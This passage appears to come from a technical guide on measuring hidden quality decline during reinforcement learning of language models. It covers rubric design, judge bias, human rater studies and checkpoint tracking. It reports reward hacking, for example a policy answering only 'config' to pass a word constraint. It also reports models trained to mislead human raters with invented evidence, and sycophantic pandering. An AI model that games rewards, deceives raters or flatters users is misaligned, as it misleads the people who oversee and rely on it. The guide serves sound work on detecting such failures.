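| Lists several things | Presence | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | Presence | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimer | Presence | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | Presence | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
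| Avoids a named fault | Absence | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Makes no false statements | Absence | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

The share of presence-based items met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplying each change by its weight shows that presence-based items account for nearly all of the 13.5-point rise in the rubric score. Safety disclaimers improved the most, and they are also among the easiest items to satisfy, since one stock sentence about seeing a doctor is often enough.

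The imbalance is hard to avoid. Someone writing a rubric about fever can list the facts that belong in a good answer but can't list every false or irrelevant statement a model might add. A catch-all item such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" helps only partly, because the judge marks it as either met or not met, so false statements after the first don't lower the score any further.

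If such an item and each required fact are all worth 4% of the weight, a policy that adds four required facts and one false statement to an answer gains 16% and loses at most 4%. It loses nothing if the answer already contained an error.

### More claims and more false claims

The average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Mahmoud and colleagues also extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints, and found that the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones both rose.

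They then tested whether these increases went together with higher rubric scores. A simple correlation across all the answers would mislead, because hard prompts tend to produce both low rubric scores and many errors. So for each prompt, they subtracted its average over the eight checkpoints from every value, which leaves only the changes during training. The table shows the resulting correlations. (Those with length use all 500 prompts.)

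| Share of items met | Length | Claims | Incorrect claims | Incorrect share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | +0.53 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based items contained more claims and more incorrect claims, but not a higher share of incorrect claims. The trained policy's individual statements may therefore be no less reliable than before, but readers see more false ones because it makes more statements.

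Longer answers alone could produce much of the measured decline in factual correctness, because the judges' scale depended on the number of errors. An answer with one or two false claims scored 5, and an answer with five or more scored 1. If a tenth of all claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and scores 5, while an answer with 50 claims has five errors and scores 1. The extra errors are still harmful to a parent following the advice, but the remedy might be shorter answers rather than better knowledge.

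Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. Their explanation is that presence-heavy rubrics push the policy towards long answers, which then contain more errors. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a second policy on rubrics with more weight on faults. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences in difficulty but not trends over training, so any two quantities that rise steadily over the eight checkpoints will still correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

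### When a program gives the reward

The same idea applies to verifiable rewards. Many instruction-following tasks combine a request with a constraint that a program can check, such as "explain this function, using no word more than five times". The program does not assess the explanation, so an evaluator can score separately whether the answer meets the constraint and how well it serves the request.

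Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, did this in five settings: two small Qwen3 models, each with and without written reasoning, and the 8B model Tülu 3. They trained each with GRPO on about 95,000 prompts, rewarding the share of constraints each answer met. They then tested the models on IFBench, a benchmark of such tasks, and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate the quality of each answer from 1 to 10. Quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96, while average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100.

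In one of their examples, the task was to explain a Python function under the constraint on repeated words. The starting policy gave a short, accurate explanation that met the constraint, and the judge gave it 7 out of 10. The trained policy answered only "config", which also met the constraint, and the judge gave it 1.

Constraints could lower quality even without reward hacking, since it is harder to explain something well while following an odd rule about words. In Yoon and colleagues' results, quality still fell by 1.26 points on prompts where both the starting and the trained policy met the constraints, so compliance doesn't fully explain the decline. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where only the trained policy met them.

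The judge's own preferences are a more serious concern here. Its instructions included depth and creativity, which are hard to show in a short answer, and in one setting the average answer shrank from 485 tokens (words or parts of words) to 152. A bias toward longer answers could explain some of the fall in judged quality, but is unlikely to explain all of it, given answers like "config". The trained policies also did worse than their starting versions on most measures from three other benchmarks, improving in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Those benchmarks have criteria for the content of an answer as well as its form.

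The pattern also appears in OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Yoon and colleagues took three checkpoints that had been trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and compared each with the corresponding checkpoint after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave lower-quality answers. The reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the constraint reward caused the decline.

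Large commercial-scale models can give empty answers of the same kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for quality on one request without a constraint. When the same request also required exactly five numbers, the model returned little more than the digits 0 to 4, which passed the check but scored 2.00 for quality. The unconstrained request is a useful control because it shows that the model could have answered well.

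The qualities the reward left out got worse as answers grew longer in the medical runs and as answers grew shorter in these runs, so an alarm triggered only by increasing length would have missed the second case.

### Judges have tastes of their own

All these results rely on language models judging quality without a rubric, and there is good evidence that these models often pick the wrong answer.

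In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a paper from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section from each of a set of high-quality computer science papers and asked a model to write a replacement of similar length. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as both writers and judges. When asked only which version was better, the judges preferred the AI-written section to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

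A standard rubric made the bias worse, though some bias remained without it. When GPT-5.6 generated criteria for each missing section, the AI version scored higher every time. The criteria tended to list the claims, methods and results that the section should convey, so they rewarded a summary of the whole paper and penalised the expert for deliberately leaving things out. The audit found the same weakness in the medical rubrics.

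The study assumes that the expert's section is the better one, but its human check didn't compare AI writing with the expert originals. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred a model trained with their improved rubrics to the untrained version by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers, and by 19 to 1 on stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) pointed out, when Meta first announced the work in September, that this comes to 38 judgements.

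Other studies do compare judges with people. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a model judge gave them an Elo rating (a score computed from wins and losses, as in chess) of only 310 for overall usefulness, against 2490 for GPT-5.2. The judge agreed moderately well with the experts on whether a review covered the expected papers, but struggled to assess whether its claims had support. In the LessWrong post *on slop 1*, the author ranked passages blind and preferred human text to a model's rewrite in 90% of cases, while the post's judge did so in 5%.

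Model judges can also disagree with experts when comparing AI answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had specialists and model judges compare the same answers. The two groups generally agreed on which system was best but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, measured how closely each judge's ranking matched the specialists'. It was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. The judges also reported wider margins of victory than the specialists did, so the size of a rating change is less reliable than its direction.

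How much a judge's known biases weaken a rubric-free result depends on which answers they favour. In the medical test, both answers came from versions of the same Qwen model, so a judge's preference for AI prose over human prose, or for its own writing, should matter little. A preference for broad coverage would have helped the trained policy, which lost anyway. That makes the result more credible, although the instruction to favour short, accurate answers would have worked against the trained policy. In the instruction-following runs, a preference for length and depth would have made the decline look larger than it was.

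Changing the instructions can reverse the verdict. Li and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt that generated their rubrics to make expert sections score higher than the model's. On held-out papers, the experts' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 and the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised criteria rewarded selectivity and concision instead of coverage. These criteria may well be better, but the researchers chose them because they favored the experts, so the reversal can't prove that the experts wrote better sections.

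Their training results have a similar selection problem. On a scale where expert writing scores 10, one round of training raised the model's score on the first set of revised rubrics from 8.1 to 11.0 but lowered its score on a second set from 10.4 to 7.0. Training may have improved some qualities at the expense of others, but the researchers wrote the second set to expose the newly trained model's weaknesses, so they were bound to find some decline. This selection problem is another reason to choose the rating dimensions before training.

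Judges can also overlook changes that a simple count would reveal. When Li and colleagues trained a model to continue stories, its rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while its average sentence grew from 13.4 to 27.1 words. Sentences in the human originals averaged 17.1 words. Counts like this don't depend on any judge's taste, though they can't show which story is better.

### Controlling for order and length

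A judge may favour whichever answer it reads first. Suppose that in 100 comparisons it prefers answer A in 42 and answer B in 28 regardless of order, and picks whichever comes first in the other 30. A wins 72% of the comparisons if it always comes first and 42% if it always comes second. The developer should therefore present every pair in both orders.

There are two common ways to combine the results. Mahmoud and colleagues averaged the scores from the two orders. In their pairwise comparisons, Yoon and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise recorded a tie worth half a win. In the invented example, this gives A a win rate of 57% (42 + 15). The second method also shows how often the judge's choice changes with the order. If it changes on most pairs, the answers are probably too similar, or the judge too unreliable, for the win rate to mean much.

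Length is harder to control. Without a limit, the models in Li and colleagues' study wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their rubric scores. The researchers therefore asked each writer to stay within about 15% of the original's word count. The judges still preferred the AI writing, so length doesn't explain their preference.

When a policy's answers have grown longer during training, a length limit can hide damage, because the excess length may itself be the damage. It is best to compare the policies both with and without the limit. Suppose the trained policy wins 25% of comparisons without a limit. If it wins 48% when both policies must write 200 words, most of the problem is length. If it wins only 30%, something else has deteriorated as well.

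A length limit can also change the behaviour under study. Li and colleagues noticed that models spent a lot of their reasoning on counting words. Comparing only existing answers of similar length avoids this, but if most answers have nearly tripled in length, the few remaining pairs won't be typical. For factual accuracy, the developer can leave length alone and report both the number of false claims per answer and the share of claims that are false.

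## Testing with human evaluators

Model judges may prefer different answers than people do and miss flaws that people would notice, so at some point a developer has to have people evaluate the answers. Human evaluation is expensive, and people also make mistakes, which a policy can learn to exploit.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with rewards from a reward model trained on people's choices between summaries. To test how far they could optimise this reward, they trained policies with different penalties on KL divergence and had people compare the resulting summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better than before. With stronger optimisation, people's approval fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually people liked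 the summaries less as the reward rose.

### Choosing the raters and the question

The coverage list helps the developer decide who should rate the answers. Only a clinician can reliably spot a wrong dose, but a parent without medical training is the better judge of whether an answer makes the next step clear. If a lay rater prefers the longer and more confident of two medical answers, that is weak evidence about their accuracy.

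Raters also need training. In an earlier project on summaries, raters gave high marks to text that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their work throughout. The raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on only 73%. Since even careful people often disagree about summaries, a model judge that matches them about three-quarters of the time may be doing as well as anyone could. But raters who learn to agree with the researchers also learn to miss the same things. For tasks on which people reasonably disagree, Stiennon and colleagues recommend including the groups the technology affects.

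Comparing two answers is easier than giving each a number, because raters don't have to agree on what a 5 means. But a comparison shows only which answer is better, not why, so it helps to collect ratings of separate qualities too. Stiennon and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. They also relied on ratings for news articles, because their models' summaries were about half as long as the competing models' summaries, which made direct comparisons hard to interpret.

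When raters can judge a quality as right or wrong, narrow questions work best. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested models that generate images from written descriptions. For each image, raters marked a short list of statements, such as "the laptop is left of the pizza", true or false. An image counted as correct only if every statement was true. For text, a programmer could mark each sentence of an explanation true or false, which would give a count of false statements instead of a general impression.

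Raters' time and tools should also fit what the developer wants to measure. To learn how users will react to an answer, the developer should give raters about as much time as users would spend on it. Raters who are checking whether the answer is true need the source documents, a way to run the code, and enough time to use both.

### Blinding, order and a plan fixed in advance

Raters who know which answers come from the trained policy may expect them to be better, so the developer hides which checkpoint wrote each answer. This doesn't work if raters can recognize the trained policy by its style. Bhatnagar checked for this by asking one rater to guess which model made each of 48 images, half from the trained model and half from the original. The rater got 20 right, no better than chance. If training has tripled the length of a policy's answers, a rater could probably identify them. Hiding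 the checkpoint would then achieve little, and the developer should report that alongside the result.

The order of the prompts and the order of the two answers in each pair should both be random, so that raters' tiredness or growing strictness doesn't affect one policy more than the other. It also helps if the same person judges both answers to a prompt, because a strict rater then marks both down. In one of Bhatnagar's tests, raters saw several of the original model's images for one prompt in a row, but saw each of the trained model's images among images for other prompts. Bhatnagar warns that this may have favoured the original model.

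Written rules for borderline cases reduce disagreement between raters. In one set of 407 images, two raters disagreed on 46, and the same rater was stricter in 44 of these. Many disputes were about colour, for instance whether a cut watermelon counts as pink. After everyone received rules for such cases, the two raters disagreed on only 12 of 408 images. However, they knew that these images had caused disputes, which may have made them more careful.

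Before collecting any ratings, the developer should write down:

- the prompts, the number of pairs and the exact question
- the main comparison, and the size of decline that would count as harm
- how to count ties, and what to do with missing or mistaken ratings
- the groups of prompts for which to report separate results

Bhatnagar's study shows why the last two matter. It compared two ways to get a correct image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One was to generate a single image with a version trained by reinforcement learning (RL). The other was to generate 16 images with the original model and have a vision-language model, which can read both images and text, pick the best. In a first human check on 398 prompts, the picked images were correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the RL images. Bhatnagar added this check only after two automatic judges disagreed, and so treats it as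 exploratory.

Bhatnagar then fixed a plan, drew new images and repeated the check, finding a gap of 6.5 points. After finishing, a rater reported a possible mistake, and rating seven images again changed one label and reduced the gap to 6.3 points. Bhatnagar reports both figures but keeps the first as the planned result. In the plan, Bhatnagar had also made a separate group of the prompts that specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. The RL images were ahead by 39 points on these prompts and about level on all the others, so the overall gap of 6.5 points describes neither group well.

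### How many comparisons are enough

If training has changed nothing, the trained policy should win about half of its untied comparisons with the starting policy. The number of untied pairs needed to detect a lower win rate, p, is roughly

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% in total, across both directions. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real fall of this size four times in five. For a fall from 50% to 45%, the top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780 pairs.

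| True win rate after training | Untied pairs needed | Total pairs if 40% are ties |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 780 | about 1,300 |
| 40% | about 190 | about 320 |
| 35% | about 85 | about 140 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs, so a small test that finds no difference is weak evidence that there is none. Bhatnagar's original plan included human ratings for only 80 prompts. On these, the gap between the picked images and the RL images was 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 points ahead. The full set of 398 prompts later showed the 5.5-point gap, which lies inside that interval.

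Taking a majority vote among several raters makes the verdict on each pair more reliable, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of prompts. If three people each rate the same 260 pairs, the developer has 780 ratings but a sample of only 260 prompts.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on what the policy is compared with. Stiennon and colleagues compared each policy with human-written summaries, which puts many policies on one scale. But to detect a fall in this win rate from 50% to 45% between two checkpoints, the developer must estimate both rates, which takes about 1,560 untied pairs for each. The total is four times the number needed to compare the two checkpoints directly.

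Even 780 pairs can miss a rare but serious failure. If one answer in 500 recommends a dangerous dose, a sample of 780 will contain one or two such answers on average, and about a fifth of samples will contain none. Prompts chosen to provoke such failures are a better way to find them.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge labels

Few developers can afford a thousand expert ratings per checkpoint, but a model judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name, uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's average:

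estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (human mark − judge mark) on a few answers

Suppose a judge marks 2,000 answers as acceptable (1) or not (0), and its marks average 0.62. People and the judge both mark another 200, and the human marks are 0.08 lower on average. The estimated share of answers people would accept is then 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54. The judge can be biased, because subtracting 0.08 corrects for its average error. But both sets of answers must be random samples from the same checkpoint and the same kind of prompt. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong.

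The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(V(human − judge) / 200 + V(judge) / 2,000)

where V is the variance. The first term usually dominates, so the gain in precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual answers.

| Method | Margin of error | Human labels that would do as well alone |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | ±6.9 points | 200 |
| With a judge that disagrees on 20% of answers | ±6.5 points | about 230 |
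| With a judge that disagrees on 10% of answers | ±4.7 points | about 420 |

A good judge therefore doubles the value of the human labels, while a mediocre one adds almost nothing. If the judge disagreed with the human labels on more than about 23% of answers, using it would make the estimate less precise than using those labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight.

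### Why each checkpoint needs its own correction

The difference between people's scores and the judge's can change during training, so a correction measured once beforehand may be wrong for later checkpoints. In an invented example, the judge's average before training is 0.55 and people's is 0.02 lower, so the true level is about 0.53. After training, the judge's average is 0.62 and people's is 0.08 lower, which gives 0.54. A developer who reused the old correction would get 0.60 and report a gain of 0.07 instead of 0.01.

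Bhatnagar's second check shows how much the correction can vary, even between two sources of images for the same prompts.

| | Picked from 16 original images | One RL image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct according to people | 71.1% | 77.6% |
| Correct according to the vision-language judge | 78.1% | 74.6% |
| Correction needed | −7.0 points | +3.0 points |

The judge ranked the wrong method higher. Applying the correction measured on the RL images to the picked images would have given an estimate of 81.1%, which is 10 points too high.

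Most of the problem came from wrong images that the judge accepted. It passed 40.9% of the picked images that people called wrong (47 of 115), but only 6.7% of the wrong RL images (6 of 89). The first check found a smaller difference in the same direction, 34.7% against 18.8%, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Raising the judge's threshold from 0.5 to 0.82 barely helped, as it still passed 40.0% of the wrong picked images and 5.6% of the wrong RL images.

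This probably happened because the picker and the judge were similar models. The picker had chosen each of these images over 15 others, so the errors that remained were ones a vision-language model tends to miss. The RL model had trained on a different kind of reward, a program that detects objects and checks their colours. A judge of that kind made the opposite error. It passed 86.7% of the correct RL images but only 75.6% of the correct picked images, which exaggerated the RL model's lead.

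Each judge thus overrated images that something similar to it had selected or rewarded. The images that the vision-language judge overrated were not the RL images, so the 40.9% is evidence about selection rather than damage from training. But training on a judge's scores is also a form of selection, and a judge that resembles the training judge is likely to overrate images more as training goes on.

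Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar shift with text. ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one, matched people's choices in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained without reinforcement learning. For summaries from the models trained on human feedback, it matched them in about 50%, no better than chance.

### When people accept more wrong answers

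Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human marks are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that this assumption can fail because training may also change how often people are wrong.

Both tasks had known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned twice as much for a correct decision as for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and none of them saw the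 same question twice.

The rewards used in training approximated human approval. For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on users' general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, a program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

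| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, so better answers explain almost none of the increase in approval. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, which rules out a change in question difficulty as the cause. With the task-specific reward model, raters' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between the two options.

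The raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained programming model's programs than on the original's, so they weren't careless. The trained reading model had become better at inventing evidence and keeping its argument consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

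The study used models with about 7 billion parameters, short time limits and raters who were not specialists, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But developers can copy its main safeguard, which is to check raters against known answers. If a tenth of the items in every human test have known answers, a developer can calculate at each checkpoint how often raters accept a wrong one. If approval and false acceptances rise together, the higher approval is not evidence of better answers. More time, access to sources and a second rater with relevant expertise should reduce the errors, although Wen and colleagues didn't test by how much.

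Later work looks at users whose approval is a poor guide to begin with. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models on the satisfaction of simulated users. Half of these users wanted agreement with their politics or support for something harmful, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. The rest were more open to other views. The researchers then measured how much more each model pandered to the first group than to the second.

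The difference shrank with model size when the model played a life coach (rank correlation −0.84), but grew when it gave general advice (+0.81) or discussed politics (+0.72). A language model played the users, so these figures don't measure how real people would behave. Still, they are a reason for developers not to assume that a larger model is safer, and to report satisfaction separately for users seeking validation, since average satisfaction could rise while advice to this group gets worse.

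### Tests in which people confirmed the gains

Human evaluators don't always find that training on a composite reward made a model's answers worse. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models on a reward that combined a rubric score, a judge's overall rating and, where a prompt had constraints that code could verify, the share of those that the answer met. They then used 150 prompts for writing and other open-ended tasks to compare one 7B model before and after training. Three non-experts saw each pair of answers in random order, without knowing which was which, and could declare a tie.

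| Majority verdict | Trained model wins | Tie | Trained model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |
| Four model judges | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

The human evaluators seem less enthusiastic than the judges mainly because they declared more ties. Excluding ties, the trained model won 85% of pairs according to the human evaluators and 83% according to the judges. With 89 untied pairs, a result this lopsided is very unlikely to be due to chance.

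Weng and colleagues describe the test as a small diagnostic check. It supports the claim that readers generally prefer the trained model's answers, at least on these prompts. It is much weaker evidence about accuracy, because the instructions listed factuality as one of several things to consider, and non-experts without reference material could easily miss a false statement in an otherwise better answer. A developer worried about accuracy would have to count errors separately.

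Human raters also confirmed that reinforcement learning had improved the image model in Bhatnagar's study. In a third check, they judged 79.1% of the RL images correct, compared with 58.0% of single images from the original model. That is a gain of about 21 points, compared with about 27 according to the automatic judges. Because the raters judged each image separately, they could not notice that the trained model's images had become more alike. By an automatic measure of variety, 32 images for the same prompt amounted to about 4.9 clearly different ones before training and 3.1 after. To test for a loss of variety, the developer has to show raters several answers to the same prompt together.

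### The GPT-4o update and the testers' doubts

Different kinds of human evidence can conflict, as they did before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, which had added users' ratings to the reward. According to OpenAI, people in a small user trial seemed to like the new model, but some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off.

The testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good evaluation results. It released the update on 25 April, relying on the positive signals from users, and began to withdraw it three days later. It later called the release the wrong decision.

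The user trial gave less independent support than it appeared to, because it measured users' approval, which the reward already included. A model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both the reward and the trial. Only the testers judged something other than users' approval, but there were too few of them to prove anything, and their impressions alone couldn't show what had gone wrong.

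A better response to such unease would be to test the specific worry quickly. The developer could ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, write a hundred similar prompts, and have new raters compare the old and new models without knowing which is which. OpenAI has since said that it will give more weight to hands-on testing and will block a release over behavioural concerns even when the metrics look good. For this to work, the developer has to specify in the plan, in advance, who can stop a release and what evidence would let it go ahead.

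### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

For code, the most relevant human judgement often comes from a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. They want a change to pass the tests, but also to be readable, include tests for the new behaviour, and fit the rest of the project.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared whether code passes tests with whether it is ready to merge. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR judged that none of its changes was ready to merge as it stood. Common faults were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality. With only 18 tasks, the true share of mergeable changes could still have been well above zero. If it were 10%, a sample of this size would contain none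 about 15% of the time.

Newer models do much better. The coding company Cognition launched the benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to grade code changes by whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison.

We can't tell from either result whether training on test results made code harder to maintain. A low merge rate may only mean that the model was never good at writing maintainable code. To show a decline, the developer needs the merge rate of the same model before that training, on the same tasks and with the same reviewers. The changes under review should also include some written by people, because maintainers reject many of those too.

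The choice of denominator can also make quality appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose the starting policy passes the tests on 40 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 15 of those changes. After training, the policy passes on 60 tasks, and maintainers would merge its changes on the same 15 tasks and on 3 of the 20 newly passed tasks. The share of passing changes they would merge has fallen from 37.5% to 30%, even though the number they would merge has risen from 15 to 18. The new passes probably come from harder tasks, where clean code is also harder to write. A developer should therefore report the merge rate over all tasks, and check separately whether maintainers now reject changes on tasks where they would have accepted the starting policy's work.

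## Following the scores through training and dating the decline

Tests before and after training show whether a quality got worse, but not when. Repeating the same tests at regular intervals throughout the run lets a developer find when the decline began. The developer can then go back to an earlier checkpoint, and can read answers from before and after that point to see what changed.

### What to record at each checkpoint

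At each checkpoint, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts that it never trains on. The developer then plots:

- the training reward, averaged over that step's training prompts
- the proxy score, which the training judge gives the answers to the fixed prompts
- the gold score, which a reference judge gives the same answers
- each unchecked quality on the coverage list

Here is an invented run with two unchecked qualities.

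| Step | Training reward | Proxy score | Gold score | False statements per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 48 | 40 | 1.0 | 300 |
| 100 | 65 | 60 | 48 | 1.0 | 340 |
| 200 | 76 | 68 | 52 | 1.5 | 520 |
| 300 | 84 | 73 | 52 | 2.1 | 700 |
| 400 | 90 | 77 | 47 | 2.9 | 880 |

Up to step 100 all the scores rise and the answers are no less accurate, so the policy is probably learning what the developer wants. Between steps 200 and 300 the gold score levels off while the proxy score keeps rising. After step 300 the gold score falls, which is overoptimization. But false statements had already increased by half at step 200, when the gold score was still improving, so a developer watching only the gold score would have noticed the problem at least 100 steps late.

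A flat gold score can mean that the policy has nothing more to learn from this reward, or that gains in some qualities are cancelling out losses in others. The separate measures help distinguish these cases. If the proxy score falls along with the gold score, the cause is more likely to be a fault in the training run, such as garbled output, than reward hacking.

### Two judges, every 20 steps

Yang and colleagues followed Qwen3 models in this way while training them on medical and science rubrics. Every 20 steps, each model answered test prompts that were not in its training data, and two judges graded the answers. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, gave the proxy score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, gave the gold score. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training answer.

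The medical test used 1,000 prompts from the hard part of HealthBench, none of them in the medical training set. The science training set was built from ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, so the science test used only the 368 ResearchQA validation prompts that did not appear in training. Both tests had their own rubrics, so a policy gained nothing by learning the wording of the training rubrics. In the medical test, a falling score might only mean that the training no longer carried over to HealthBench's kind of prompt. Gold scores on prompts held back from the medical training set would help show whether this was the cause.

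In the medical run with the 8B model and ordinary rubric training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. The proxy score kept rising, to 72%, and the proxy-gold gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score peaked near step 200 and had fallen by more than 21 points, to about 46%, by step 600. The smaller models showed the same pattern. Except for the peaks, the scores in this table are averages over steps 400 to 600.

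| Task and model size | Peak gold score | Later gold score | Later overclaim fraction | Later training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 98.0% |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9% | 23.2% | 47.1% | 96.9% |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8% | 16.3% | 57.6% | 97.2% |
| Science, 8B | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% | 94.8% |
| Science, 4B | 63.2% | 41.6% | 46.7% | 96.2% |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3% | 34.4% | 48.3% | 92.7% |

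The training reward was above 92% in every run, so it gave no hint of these differences.

The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects. At step 600 of the 8B medical run, the training judge accepted 87.7% of the criteria that earn points and the gold judge accepted 48.7%. The training judge overclaimed on 41.5% and underclaimed on 2.5%, where underclaiming means rejecting what the gold judge accepted. The 39-point gap between the acceptance rates equals the overclaims minus the underclaims, so a gap alone can hide errors that cancel out. Here, almost all the errors were in the policy's favour.

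The overclaim fraction covers every criterion the policy currently gets credit for, so it fluctuates less between checkpoints than the exploitation rate described earlier, which covers only newly credited criteria. Because two judges disagree about many criteria even before training, the rise in the fraction is more informative than its level.

### Can a biased judge create a false decline?

Claude isn't a perfect judge either, so its score might have fallen for reasons unrelated to quality. Yang and colleagues answer that a fixed bias shifts a curve up or down without changing its shape. If a judge marks everything 10 points too low, true averages of 40, 45 and 43 become 30, 35 and 33, and the peak is still in the middle. A fixed bias in either judge can change the size of the gap, but it can't make the gold curve fall while the proxy curve rises, so the researchers interpret only how the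 curves diverge, not how large the gap is.

The argument holds only if the judge's average error is the same at every checkpoint, and that error can change even when the judge's biases don't. For example, a gold judge might deduct 10 points from any answer with a bulleted list, whatever the answer contains. If the share of answers with lists grows from 10% to 90% during training, the average deduction grows from 1 point to 9. The gold score then falls by 8 points even if quality stays the same.

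The researchers acknowledge this weakness and look to the answers themselves for other evidence. Late in ordinary training, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content. In the science run, every late answer hit the length limit. A quirk of Claude's taste seems unlikely to explain low scores on such answers. The length limit may explain part of the fall, however, because an answer that stops halfway misses criteria it might have met later. Letting the saved checkpoints write longer answers would show how large that part is.

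The most direct check is to have people compare answers from the peak checkpoint with those from the last one. If they also prefer the earlier answers, a drifting bias in the gold judge is no longer a good explanation of the decline.

### When the training judge seems to change

The training judge's strictness may also vary during a run. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model for virtual try-on, which means editing a photo so that the person appears to wear a given garment. In one of their runs, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each prompt and marked the images against it. The share of rubric items that it marked as failed changed as follows.

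| Stage of training | Rubric items failed |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40 | 3% |
| Step 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

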